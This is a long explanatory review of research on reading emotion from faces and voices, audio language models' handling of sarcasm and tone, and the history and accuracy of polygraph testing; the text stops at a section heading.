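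Posed expressions may differ from spontaneous ones without being false. Some evidence suggests that different neural circuits control deliberate and involuntary facial movements, so people may have one set of expressions for communicating and another that they make without planning.

Even skilled actors do not stick to stereotypical expressions when portraying a detailed situation. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave well-known actors scenarios that contained no emotion words. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into the biker's Harley.

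Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes how the researchers asked 839 volunteers to read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Three experts coded the facial movements in 604 photographs. If each emotion had its own expression, scenarios that evoked anger should have produced similar faces, and those faces should have been rare in other scenarios.

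The actors met that standard only partly. They portrayed fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity, but no other emotion reached that level.

The researchers also tested how observers interpreted the faces. One group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another group of 845 rated each face together with its scenario. The second group's ratings depended mainly on the scenario. People who saw only the face often interpreted it differently.

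These results show how actors portray emotions, not what people's faces do when they are really angry. The scenarios may also have evoked several emotions at once. The biker could be shocked as well as furious, and basic emotion theory would then predict a mixed expression. But the study is strong evidence against treating the standard six faces as the normal way to express those emotions, because actors' livelihoods depend on audiences understanding what they express.

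The standard facial expressions may also be unusual in early life, according to a study covered in KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* (November 2026). If so, they are a poor sample of what children see as they learn about emotion.

### The photograph of Serena Williams

Barrett has often illustrated the role of context with a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Her mouth is wide open as if she were screaming, and when the photograph is cropped to show only her face, many people think she is terrified. Barrett's 2022 article *Context Reconsidered* opens with a similar description of a woman whose mouth is agape and who seems "terrified out of her wits".

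Probability is one way to explain why the full picture changes the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that this face is twice as common in moments of terror as in moments of triumph. If terror and triumph were otherwise equally likely, terror would be the better guess, at odds of 2 to 1. But for a player who has just won a match, triumph might be 1,000 times as likely as terror before anyone looks at her face. Taking her face into account would lower those odds to 500 to 1, still in favour of triumph.

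The face is still evidence in this calculation because it halves the odds of triumph, but the context matters far more. On the stairs of a burning building, terror would already be likely, and the same open mouth would make it even more likely.

Basic emotion theorists can accept all this and say that facial expressions are ambiguous signals that context helps to resolve, as it does with a word like "bank". Constructionists doubt that the face has an emotional meaning of its own without context, and they expect the situation to influence the facial movement itself as well as its interpretation.

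The photograph can't settle that disagreement. It is a single frame chosen because it misleads people, and a few seconds of video might have made Williams's joy obvious.

### Many graded expressions

Keltner and Alan Cowen think both sides have focused on far too few emotions. They think testing whether each of six emotions has a single expression reveals little about the wider range. Williams's face may look like fear mainly because "triumph" is not among the usual choices.

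Their alternative, called semantic space theory, represents each emotional experience or expression as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers collect many varied examples, have people rate them with many emotion words, and work out statistically how many dimensions they need to explain the ratings. For example, one dimension would cover both "awe" and "surprise" if their ratings always rose and fell together, but awe would need its own dimension if its ratings varied separately in a consistent way.

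Studies of this kind have found more than 20 kinds of emotion, which blend into one another without sharp boundaries. Keltner and Cowen think this counts against the older basic emotion theory, which has only a few separate categories. They also think the studies count against constructionists who say emotions are built from simpler ingredients such as pleasantness and arousal, because specific concepts like anger explained people's judgements better than those ingredients did.

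The best-known study in this tradition is *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide*, which Cowen, Keltner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. They used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network scored faces for 16 kinds of expression, including awe, pain and triumph, while others identified the context from the images or accompanying text. Expressions labelled awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those labelled pain in videos of weightlifting. Across 12 world regions, these associations between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved.

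This is better evidence of similarity between cultures than a few posed photographs, because the videos show people in real settings. But the 70% describes how similar the patterns were from one region to another, not the share of people the network was right about. Faces labelled awe could be more common at fireworks displays in every region even if most spectators' faces showed no awe.

The network learned to score expressions from the judgements of human raters, who were English speakers in India. Nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The study therefore links contexts with perceived expressions, and it presented its results as findings about expressions. Barrett, one of its critics, has long objected that software trained on such judgements learns only how people interpret faces.

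The semantic space researchers have since collected self-reports, which is the right way to answer this criticism. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, published in 2024, covered 45,231 videos of people reacting to emotional clips, mainly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants said what they had felt. The researchers found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished these reported feelings. They then used a separate network to measure 36 facial features, including 31 action units, once a second, and averaged each feature over the video.

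This study is the strongest evidence so far that faces carry detailed information about what people feel, and not only about what observers see in them. It is less clear how useful that information would be for judging one person. The study found very large differences between individuals, and a pattern can be clear across 45,000 reactions but still too weak to identify how one user feels about one email. The participants were also reacting to clips, whereas a user reading a draft may be thinking about anything.

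*Dimensional space of human emotions*, however, looked for groups of similar experiences and found "no evidence for discrete emotion clusters". Its results fitted a continuous space with few dimensions. Even examples that earlier researchers had chosen as the clearest cases of basic emotions did not separate into the intended groups.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies measure different things. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* points out that Ekman's six emotions came from how people produce and recognize facial signals, while James Russell's well-known two-dimensional model came mainly from the meanings of words. The number of dimensions researchers find also depends on which examples, tasks and statistical methods they choose. So 12 or 20 isn't necessarily the number of emotions that exist.

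### Can machine learning settle the dispute?

In 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that a larger dataset would not solve the problem, because machine-learning studies reproduce the assumptions built into their data. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) reports the background to the argument, including an early attempt to turn an expression into numbers. In 2005, software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. These scores add up to 100%, as Facet's shares do, even though a painting has no feelings to measure.

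A similar problem can affect research on real people. Suppose researchers label thousands of recordings with a list of emotion words and train a classifier to predict the labels. Its success wouldn't prove that they had found a natural category of anger, because a classifier can also learn categories that people invented. One trained on photographs of the night sky could learn to identify Orion, even though its stars are at very different distances from Earth and only look like a group from here.

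The field's history made this easy to overlook. According to Campolo, the psychology of expression and machine learning fitted together so well because both relied on images of faces labeled with emotions.

Researchers can check for the problem by analysing the data again without the labels. Azari, Westlin and colleagues did this in 2020 with three datasets, covering brain activity, bodily changes and people's reported experiences. They compared classifiers trained on emotion labels with methods that grouped similar recordings without using the labels. The groups did not consistently match the emotion categories.

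*Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (2025) re-examined an earlier study that had used ratings averaged across a group to link patterns of brain activity to 34 emotion categories. The new analysis made fewer assumptions about how the data should vary. It found large differences between individuals and did not reproduce the original links.

These are good reasons to doubt that a successful classifier proves basic emotion theory or semantic space theory, but weaker reasons to doubt that a classifier can be useful. A method that groups recordings without labels tends to pick up whatever varies most, which in a set of videos might be lighting or face shape, so it could easily miss a small but real difference between angry and calm expressions. If a classifier predicts better than chance what people it wasn't trained on say they felt, it is using some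 information about their feelings, whatever the true theory of emotion is.

Some products only need to detect a facial movement. Northeastern Global News mentions a Beijing office where a Canon subsidiary installed doors that opened when someone smiled. The doors worked properly if they detected the smile, whether the employee was happy or just wanted to get in.

Barrett makes the same distinction about commercial software marketed as detecting anger. Northeastern Global News quotes her as saying that, under the best conditions, such programs can probably detect scowling, "which may or may not be an expression of anger". Even scowling is not always easy to detect. Barrett and colleagues report that 38 algorithms tested in 2017 identified action units in everyday images with less than 83% accuracy, compared with more than 90% under ideal laboratory conditions. Detection has probably improved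 since then.

### Where the two camps agree

The theoretical dispute is not close to a resolution. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that basic emotion theory explains states that regulate the body, while constructionist theory explains conscious feelings. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected the proposal and called the two approaches irreconcilable.

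Researchers on both sides agree more about the evidence that matters for software. Keltner and Cordaro accept that an emotion does not always produce the same facial movements. Barrett and colleagues write that they are "not suggesting that facial movements are meaningless", and their review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that the correlation between situations and expressions is greater than zero but less than perfect, so the extreme version of either position is wrong.

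Both camps also accept that context changes what an expression means, although they disagree about why. A quick raise of the eyebrows is a friendly greeting in some places and a general sign for "yes" in Samoa, while in Japan it is an impolite way for adults to greet each other. The same action units contribute to the supposed expressions of surprise and fear. A system that detected only the raised eyebrows could not distinguish a greeting from agreement, surprise or fear.

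Barrett (2017) thought that a robot could probably learn what one person's facial movements mean in context if it spent a long time with that person. Learning rules that apply to everyone would be much harder, even for simple head movements, because people in some cultures shake their heads to mean "yes" and nod to mean "no".

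## Can AI hear whether someone means what they say?

When the user said "fine" to the draft email, the assistant received both the word and the way the user said it. Prosody can change what a sentence means. "You're sending it today" is usually a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. Stress on "today" may imply that tomorrow would be better. A slow, flat "fine" can express reluctance that the written word does not.

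Sarcasm is a useful test of whether software can use tone of voice. Someone who says "Great, another apology" sarcastically means roughly the opposite of what a transcript suggests, so software that relies on the words should often get it wrong. Researchers can also label the right answer, because people who know the situation can usually tell what the speaker meant. It is much harder to label whether a straight-faced "fine" was sincere.

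Sarcastic speakers, unlike liars, want listeners to realise that they don't mean what they say, and often exaggerate their delivery to make this clear. Sarcasm should therefore be easier to detect than reluctance that someone is trying to hide. Even a perfect sarcasm detector might be useless for finding vocal cues to lying, the signals that voice stress analysers are supposed to measure, or signs of depression in speech.

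### What sarcasm sounds like

People can recognise sarcasm from prosody alone, sometimes before the speaker reaches the word that reveals it. But there is no single sarcastic tone of voice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, review earlier research and find that slow speech is one of the most consistent signs across languages. Pitch is much less consistent. Some studies of English found sarcastic speech lower in pitch than sincere speech, and others found it higher. Two studies of Cantonese also had conflicting results.

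Chen and colleagues then measured 66 vocal features in 1,202 English clips from sitcoms and 2,705 Mandarin clips from televised stand-up comedy. About half the clips in each set were sarcastic. The English sarcasm was lower in pitch, had louder peaks and lasted longer. The Mandarin sarcasm also lasted longer, but it stood out mainly for its long pauses and its many rises and falls in pitch. Average pitch was not among the main differences in Mandarin, so low pitch would help identify sarcasm in the English clips but not much in the Mandarin ones.

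All these speakers were performing for an audience. Sarcasm between colleagues may be quieter, and a performer's habits may not be typical of other speakers of the language.

### More sound, more false alarms

In the same study, researchers tested how two open multimodal models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, used the voice. They removed studio laughter and other noise from the clips, then asked each model under five conditions whether a clip was sarcastic. In some conditions, they filtered out the higher frequencies, which left the melody and rhythm of the speech but made the words almost impossible to recover.

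The table gives Qwen3-Omni's F1 scores on the largest part of each dataset. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value.

| What the model received | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67% | 68% |
| Full speech | 67% | 70% |
| Filtered speech | 24% | 12% |
| Transcript and full speech | 66% | 71% |
| Transcript and filtered speech | 63% | 69% |

The model scored low on filtered speech because, without the words, it called almost nothing sarcastic. The other scores are harder to interpret. Half the clips are sarcastic, so a program that called every clip sarcastic would have an F1 of 67% while being right only half the time.

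Averaged across all parts of the datasets, adding full speech to the transcript gave Qwen3-Omni 98 more false alarms and 75 fewer misses per 1,000 English clips, and 86 more false alarms and 97 fewer misses per 1,000 Mandarin clips. Overall, it made slightly more errors in English and slightly fewer in Mandarin. The model caught more sarcasm with audio because it became more likely to label any clip sarcastic. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that audio did not improve the detection of true sarcasm.

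Chen and colleagues looked at sincere clips that the model classified correctly from the transcript alone but called sarcastic when it also received audio. Compared with other sincere clips, these tended to have higher pitch, with more irregular pauses in Mandarin and more frequent pauses in English. Higher pitch was a misleading cue in English, because the sarcastic clips in the dataset actually had lower pitch. The model seemed to be using a stereotype of expressive speech in both languages.

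The differences were small, however, and might have been a coincidence, so the researchers edited a separate set of sincere clips that the models had classified correctly. They kept the words the same but raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses (by about half in the English clips). The models then called 19% to 41% of the Mandarin clips and 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, depending on the model and condition. The highest rate came from Qwen3-Omni when it received a transcript and filtered speech.

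This is good evidence that pitch and pauses caused the errors. Editing also made the recordings sound slightly worse, which could account for some of the change. But when the researchers made the reverse edit, lowering the pitch and evening out the pauses in clips that the models had wrongly flagged, 30% to 56% of the models' wrong answers became correct. The researchers chose and edited the clips to provoke this mistake, so the figure of about 60% is not an error rate for ordinary speech.

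Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning suggests how the mistake happens. For one sincere line, "You had no relationship!!", the model described the tone as playful and labeled the speaker sarcastic because that tone contradicted the serious words. Checking for such a contradiction is a sensible way to detect sarcasm, but people also raise their voices and pause when they are excited, upset or searching for a word.

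Gemini 3 Flash Preview had a milder form of the same problem. Adding full speech to the transcript raised its false alarms by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Mandarin. Edits designed for the Qwen models changed between 4.7% and 17.1% of its correct answers. Edits based on Gemini's own errors worked better, by as much as 21 points in one English condition, so its stereotype of sarcasm only partly overlaps with Qwen's.

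### When a model has the cue but does not use it

When a model gives a wrong answer about tone, the part that processes sound might have lost the cue, a later part might have misinterpreted it, or the model might have represented it correctly but given it too little weight in the answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tried to distinguish between these explanations in four audio models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

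The tests used recordings in which people spoke the same or nearly the same words as a question or a statement, or with different acted emotions, so only the voice could reveal the right answer. They did not cover sarcasm.

Peng and Nuchged first checked whether each model's internal numbers still contained the cue. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the right label from those numbers. If a probe succeeds on recordings it was not trained on, the numbers must contain some information about the label. Three models kept the cues for both intonation and emotion. Phi-4 kept the difference between questions and statements but lost much of the information about emotion.

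Next, the researchers examined the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. They translated the numbers in those layers into words from the model's vocabulary to see which label, such as "question" or "statement", the model was leaning towards. In eight of 11 combinations of model and test, this method separated the right label from the wrong ones with an AUC of at least 0.81.

They then compared this with the models' actual answers. Each model answered once from the transcript alone, once from the audio, and once from the transcript with a written note describing the tone. Suppose a model identifies 10% of questions from the transcript, 90% with the note and 34% from the audio. The note improves its score by 80 percentage points and the audio by 24, so the audio provides 30% of the possible improvement.

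For questions and statements, three models recovered between 30% and 36%. DeSTA2.5 recovered nothing because it always answered "statement", even though its internal numbers separated the two perfectly. Results for emotion ranged from 16% to 92%. Peng and Nuchged concluded that in seven of the 11 combinations, the models underused a cue they had represented. One of the other four, Audio-Flamingo-3 on a set of acted emotions, had almost no gap to explain.

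A probe can find information that does not affect the model's answer, so the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers directly. In one test, pushing Qwen2.5-Omni's numbers towards the pattern typical of angry voices raised its sensitivity to anger from 37% to 100%. Replacing the numbers from one recording with those from another also moved the answers in the expected direction.

These interventions show that the internal cue can affect the answer, but they do not fix the model. When the intervention was strong enough, the model also labeled some neutral voices "angry". High sensitivity alone doesn't show that a model can tell angry voices from neutral ones, because software that always answers "angry" also has a sensitivity of 100%. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested six audio models, including on sarcasm. It tried to strengthen the audio signal inside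 them and found no setting that restored answers based on the voice.

### Too much weight and too little

Peng and Nuchged found that prosody often has too little influence on a model's answers, while Chen and colleagues found that it can have too much. Both findings can apply to the same model. Qwen2.5-Omni appears in both studies, and on ordinary English clips, adding audio to the transcript hardly changed its false-alarm rate for sarcasm. But when the researchers raised the pitch and lengthened the pauses, it labeled at least a third of the edited English clips sarcastic.

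Intonation can separate a question from a statement fairly directly, but recognising sarcasm requires relating the voice to the words and the situation. A model may have accurate information about pitch and still have learned a bad rule for what high pitch means. Some of the confusion about sarcasm also seems to start early. In the audio-processing part of the Qwen models, the sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm already fell between typical sincere and sarcastic clips.

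Another likely factor is whether the model gets a hint that words and tone may clash. Chen and colleagues asked directly about sarcasm, which may have prompted the models to look for such a clash. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested models when the words gave no such hint. They had synthetic voices read 353 tasks, with neutral or frustrated wording and a neutral or mildly frustrated voice, and asked eight models to judge only the voice.

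When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, the models labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated, despite instructions in the prompt to ignore the words. In some models, the voice did affect the label when the words were frustrated. Seven of the eight models detected strong, acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so they could detect some emotion.

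The frustration was subtle, and human listeners classified only 65% of excerpts correctly. But the models scored between 48% and 50% on the same excerpts, no better than guessing. They included recent models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the problem is not limited to the older open models whose internals researchers can examine.

### What training can add

General-purpose models may do badly because they have had too little training for this task. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, built a large set of synthetic clips that includes positive sentences, such as "I am fine", spoken in a sad voice. Four models had to label both the emotion in the voice and the sentiment of the words. None got both right for more than 2% of the sad-sounding positive sentences. Extra training on clips of this kind significantly improved the three open models that received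 it. Human evaluators identified the intended vocal emotion in only 65% of a sample of clips, so a perfect score may not be possible.

Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, also found signs that speech contains usable information about emotion even when words and voice disagree. Audio models made more errors about emotion in those cases, in acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. But disagreement seemed, if anything, to help classifiers trained on simple measurements of the words and voice in the acted clips.

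The best positive result for sarcasm comes from a specialised system that uses only sound. Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *ProSarc*, reasoned that a sarcastic speaker's voice often departs at some point from its overall tone. Their system summarises the pitch, energy and other features of a whole utterance, tracks how the voice changes from moment to moment, and scores the mismatch between the two. Removing the part that calculates this mismatch lowered F1 by about three points.

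| Speech | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.78 |
| English podcasts | 62.9% | 63.6% | 0.68 |
| German YouTube videos | 65.6% | 61.5% | 0.63 |

The best earlier sound-only system had an F1 of 66.6% on the sitcom clips, so the newer system is a real advance. All three AUCs are above 0.5, although the German set has only 213 clips and its results are very uncertain.

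The drop from sitcoms to podcasts matters more for an assistant, because its users will sound more like podcast guests than sitcom characters. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to background noise, differences between speakers and subtler sarcasm. Half the podcast clips in the test were sarcastic, a far higher share than in most conversations. If one remark in 20 were sarcastic and the error rates stayed the same, only about 9% of the remarks the system flagged as sarcastic would be sarcastic.

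Some sarcasm may show only on the speaker's face, where better audio processing cannot detect it. Singh and colleagues took the 50 sitcom clips about which their system was least certain and had two people label them from sound alone. A third person watched the video and marked where the sarcasm occurred. In 12 clips (24%), neither listener heard sarcasm but the viewer saw it, often in a pursed lip or a polite smile. These clips were unusually difficult, so the 24% figure does not apply to sarcasm in general. The viewer also found sarcasm in all 50, which suggests a readiness to see it.

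### Voice assistants that have to act

Real-time voice systems hold a spoken conversation and can take actions during it. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four of them: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each played a recruiter phoning people about a volunteer food drive. The person answering called it a fantastic opportunity and asked to be signed up, in either a sincere or a mocking voice.

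All four systems enrolled the mocking speaker in all five runs, even though their instructions told them to check whether the speaker's verbal agreement matched "their actual willingness". When the instructions also explicitly warned them not to rely on the words alone, only Gemini declined to enrol the speaker, and only in one of five runs.

But three of the systems could usually identify the sarcasm when the researchers played them the opening line and asked about it directly. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was the exception, calling the sincere version sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic version sarcastic in only four. These figures come from repeated tests of one synthetic line in two deliveries, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

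*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on 183 scenarios in which the right action depended on the sound of a call as well as its words. In one, a bank customer says, "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing." If the customer sounds sarcastic, the system should record a refusal.

Mangla measured how often the four leading systems recognised a caller's state but still took the action the words suggested. They did so in 6% of cases of acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, but in 52% of cases of quieter states, including sarcasm, confusion and resignation. Only eight scenarios used sarcasm, too few for a dependable rate on sarcasm alone.

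Mangla estimates that recognising every cue would have raised these four systems' average score by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while choosing the right action every time they recognised a cue would have raised it by 0.28. This fits Peng and Nuchged's finding that models often represent a cue without using it. Clearer instructions can help. Gemini 3.7 Flash took the right action on 40% of emotional calls where the instructions had not said how the caller's state should affect the decision. This rose to 83% when Mangla stated the rule and also described the caller's voice in writing, but a deployed assistant would have to produce that description itself.

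No published test appears to cover sarcasm or sincerity for GPT-Live, another OpenAI voice system. *InteractionBench* (2026) tested it on timing, task accuracy, whispering, volume and keeping track of a conversation. GPT-Live passed 44 of the 52 checks on keeping track of a conversation, but none of the five abilities requires telling a sincere "sign me up" from a sarcastic one.

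## What did the polygraph show about reading honesty from the body?

Unlike a sarcastic speaker, who wants listeners to notice the tone, a user who says "fine" to get out of an argument may want to hide her reluctance. For about a century, polygraph examiners have tried to detect what people want to hide by measuring breathing, sweating and blood pressure instead of the face and voice. The polygraph has the longest research record of any attempt to read honesty from the body, much longer than that of any emotion-recognition software.

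### From Harvard to Oak Ridge

In 1915, as a graduate student at Harvard, William Moulton Marston began measuring people's blood pressure while they lied. According to the National Research Council's history of the polygraph, his son said the idea came from Marston's wife, Elizabeth, who had noticed that her blood pressure seemed to climb when she was angry or excited.

Marston offered the method to the US government in 1917 as a way to catch spies. John Shepard, who reviewed the proposal for the same Council, doubted that it would work. He wrote that any equally demanding thought or emotion could cause the same bodily reactions, so it would be practically impossible to judge an individual case. Marston later reported 97 correct results in 100 criminal cases.

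Marston also tested Frye, a murder suspect who had confessed and then withdrawn his confession, and concluded that he was innocent. The trial judge refused to admit the evidence. In 1923 an appeal court upheld that decision because the test had not gained general acceptance among scientists.

In 1921, John Larson built a machine that recorded several bodily signals at once. He published his research and doubted that the results belonged in court. Leonarde Keeler patented a machine and sold the method to businesses and government. From 1946, Keeler tested the 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site. The tests were officially voluntary, but very few people dared to refuse, and many lost their jobs. The programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion.

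Polygraph screening continued elsewhere. By 2003, according to the National Research Council, most US police departments used the polygraph when hiring, and national security agencies used it on applicants and employees.

### How the tests work

A polygraph uses sensors on the body to record breathing, sweating and changes in blood pressure, and often blood flow near the skin. Some people react strongly to everything, so the examiner compares a person's reactions to different questions rather than judging one reaction by its size.

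In the oldest kind of test, the examiner compares a person's reaction to an accusation, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", with their reaction to a neutral question, such as "Is today Friday?" But an innocent person may also react more strongly to the accusation.

The comparison question test, now the most common kind, is meant to solve this problem by giving innocent people something else to worry about. The National Research Council gives the example of a burglary investigation in which the examiner also asks, "Have you ever stolen anything?" The examiner's instructions encourage people to answer "no", which for most of them is a lie. An innocent person should worry more about this question than about the burglary, while the burglar should worry more about the burglary. In another version, the examiner tells people to lie when asked, for example, whether they told even one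 lie in their first 20 years.

The examiner or a computer then scores the differences between the reactions. The result is "deceptive" if the reactions to the burglary questions are clearly stronger, "truthful" if they are clearly weaker, and inconclusive otherwise.

The concealed information test is meant to detect recognition rather than lying. Suppose only the police and the thief know that $30 is missing. The examiner asks whether the amount was $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. People tend to react to what is significant to them, much as they notice their own name across a noisy party. The thief should therefore react most to $30.

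An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most to the right amount. The National Research Council puts the chance of reacting most to the right answer on all of five such questions, each about a different detail, at (1/5)⁵, or about one in 3,125. This assumes that the wrong answers seem equally plausible and that the five results are independent. They might not be independent for an innocent gun owner, who could react to several questions about handguns.

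This test has a clearer rationale, but investigators can use it only when they know details that have not become public. They can't use it to find out whether an employee has ever spied, because they don't know which details a guilty employee would recognise. Japan is the only country that uses it widely in criminal investigations. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) estimates that even there, it featured in only about 0.6% of criminal cases in 2018.

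### How accurate the polygraph was in studies

In 2003, a National Research Council committee reviewed 194 polygraph studies and found only 57 that met its minimum standards and had usable data on accuracy. Most of these were laboratory experiments, typically with volunteers, some of whom committed a mock crime.

The National Research Council reported a median AUC of 0.86 across the 52 laboratory datasets, which covered 3,099 examinations. The seven field datasets, from real investigations, covered 582 tests and had a median of 0.89. Both medians are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and higher than the best AUC of 0.78 for detecting sarcasm from sound alone. The council's committee concluded that polygraph tests about a specific event could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

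The committee also thought both medians were too high. Laboratory tests take place in ideal conditions, and the volunteers have little to lose. The committee found no convincing evidence that high stakes make the test more accurate. Polygraph examiners argue that real suspects should be easier to judge because guilty people react more when they could go to prison, but innocent suspects could go to prison too.

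In real investigations, examiners often know something about the case before the test, which can influence how they conduct it. Researchers also often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. This can inflate the test's measured accuracy, because a suspect who fails is more likely to confess.

The National Research Council illustrates this with an example of 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. The test's true sensitivity is therefore 67%. The police press harder when someone fails, so 30% of those who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass. That gives 60 confessions from those who failed and 10 from those who passed. A researcher who studied only the 70 suspects who confessed would find that 60 of them had failed the test, a sensitivity of 86%.

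The same process could make a worthless test look perfect. If suspects confessed only after failing the test, everyone whose confession confirmed their guilt would have failed it, even if its results were random.

### The fear of not being believed

The National Research Council's most important objection to the polygraph was that "there is no unique physiological response that indicates deception". Fear of being caught can change someone's breathing and sweating, but so can fear of a false accusation. This problem would remain even if researchers in every study knew for certain who was lying.

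A weapons scientist who has never spied may still react more to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, because being suspected of spying could end her career. Someone who has been falsely accused before may react strongly when it happens again, and so may a witness truthfully recalling a violent crime. A person lying about something trivial may stay calm.

Comparison questions reduce this problem only if they worry innocent people at least as much as the accusation does. The examiner must also choose questions that don't worry guilty people more than the accusation does. William Iacono, a psychologist and prominent critic of the polygraph, argued in *Forensic "Lie Detection"* (2001) that the test's assumptions are implausible and bias it against innocent people.

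Truthful people who expect others to distrust them may be especially likely to be judged deceptive. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may have reactions that resemble a liar's. Few studies have tested this directly, and their results are inconsistent. In one set of training examinations, false alarms were significantly more common among 81 truthful African Americans than among 320 truthful white people, but nobody published a full report. A study of 375 other tests found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups.

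Inferring deception from sweating is a reverse inference, like inferring anger from a scowl. Better sensors would measure the sweating more precisely without showing why it occurred. The committee therefore expected further work on the polygraph to improve its accuracy only modestly.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these errors would mean in screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed an AUC of 0.90, higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve in practice. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

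| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

At the suspicious threshold, the test catches most of the spies, eight in all, but investigators have to find them among the 1,606 people who failed. At the friendly threshold, investigators have only 41 people to look into, but eight spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

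At the friendly threshold, the polygraph classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

The low base rate is the cause, as in the earlier lie-detector example. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, 83% of those who failed at the suspicious threshold would be guilty.

Screening questions are also vaguer. An examiner who asks about a particular theft knows what a truthful answer would be. But an employee who is asked "Have you had any unauthorised foreign contacts?" may not know whether a chat with a tourist counts. In several studies that simulated screening, examiners could tell which people had lied during the test but not reliably which answers were lies. The National Research Council warned that a follow-up interview might therefore focus on the wrong question. A spy could satisfy the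 examiner by admitting to a minor breach, then return to work.

In *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies advised the federal government not to rely on the polygraph to find spies among its employees. The Department of Energy later limited its tests to people it had a specific reason to test. This reduced the number of employees covered from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. But the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Department of Defense more than doubled its testing over a decade, to more than 43,000 examinations in a year, mostly for screening.

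### Fooling the machine

A guilty person may be able to pass a comparison question test by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions, even if he isn't calm. He could bite his tongue or step on a tack hidden in his shoe when the examiner asks whether he has ever stolen anything. His reaction to the burglary question might then look small by comparison.

In mock-crime experiments by Charles Honts and colleagues, brief training in tricks for beating the polygraph made liars substantially less likely to be caught. Physical tricks seemed to work better than mental ones, such as counting backwards, and combining the two probably worked best. Most of the later experiments also found that examiners were poor at spotting the tricks.

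These results come mainly from one research group, and the volunteers had little at stake. The National Research Council found no studies of highly motivated people with extensive training, the people a security agency should worry about most. Innocent people may also try these tricks because they are afraid of failing, and some experiments suggest this can make them look more deceptive.

### When belief does the work

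A polygraph can produce confessions even if it can't detect lies. President Richard Nixon said in a taped conversation that he didn't know how accurate polygraphs were, but "I know they'll scare the hell out of people." The conversation is listed in the *Polygraph Document Vault*, a critics' online archive.

Examiners sometimes use a card trick, mainly to convince people that the polygraph can catch them. The person picks a playing card and then, while attached to the machine, denies having picked each card in turn. A guilty person who believes the polygraph works may confess before or after the real test, or may never apply for a sensitive job.

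The National Research Council accepted that the polygraph probably has some value in getting people to confess. But it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is working. The number of confessions is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the machine detects lies.

This belief can also do harm, because security officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other precautions around a spy who has passed. Officials who use the polygraph need to remember how often it is wrong, even though it deters people only if the public believes in it.

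### The profession's reply

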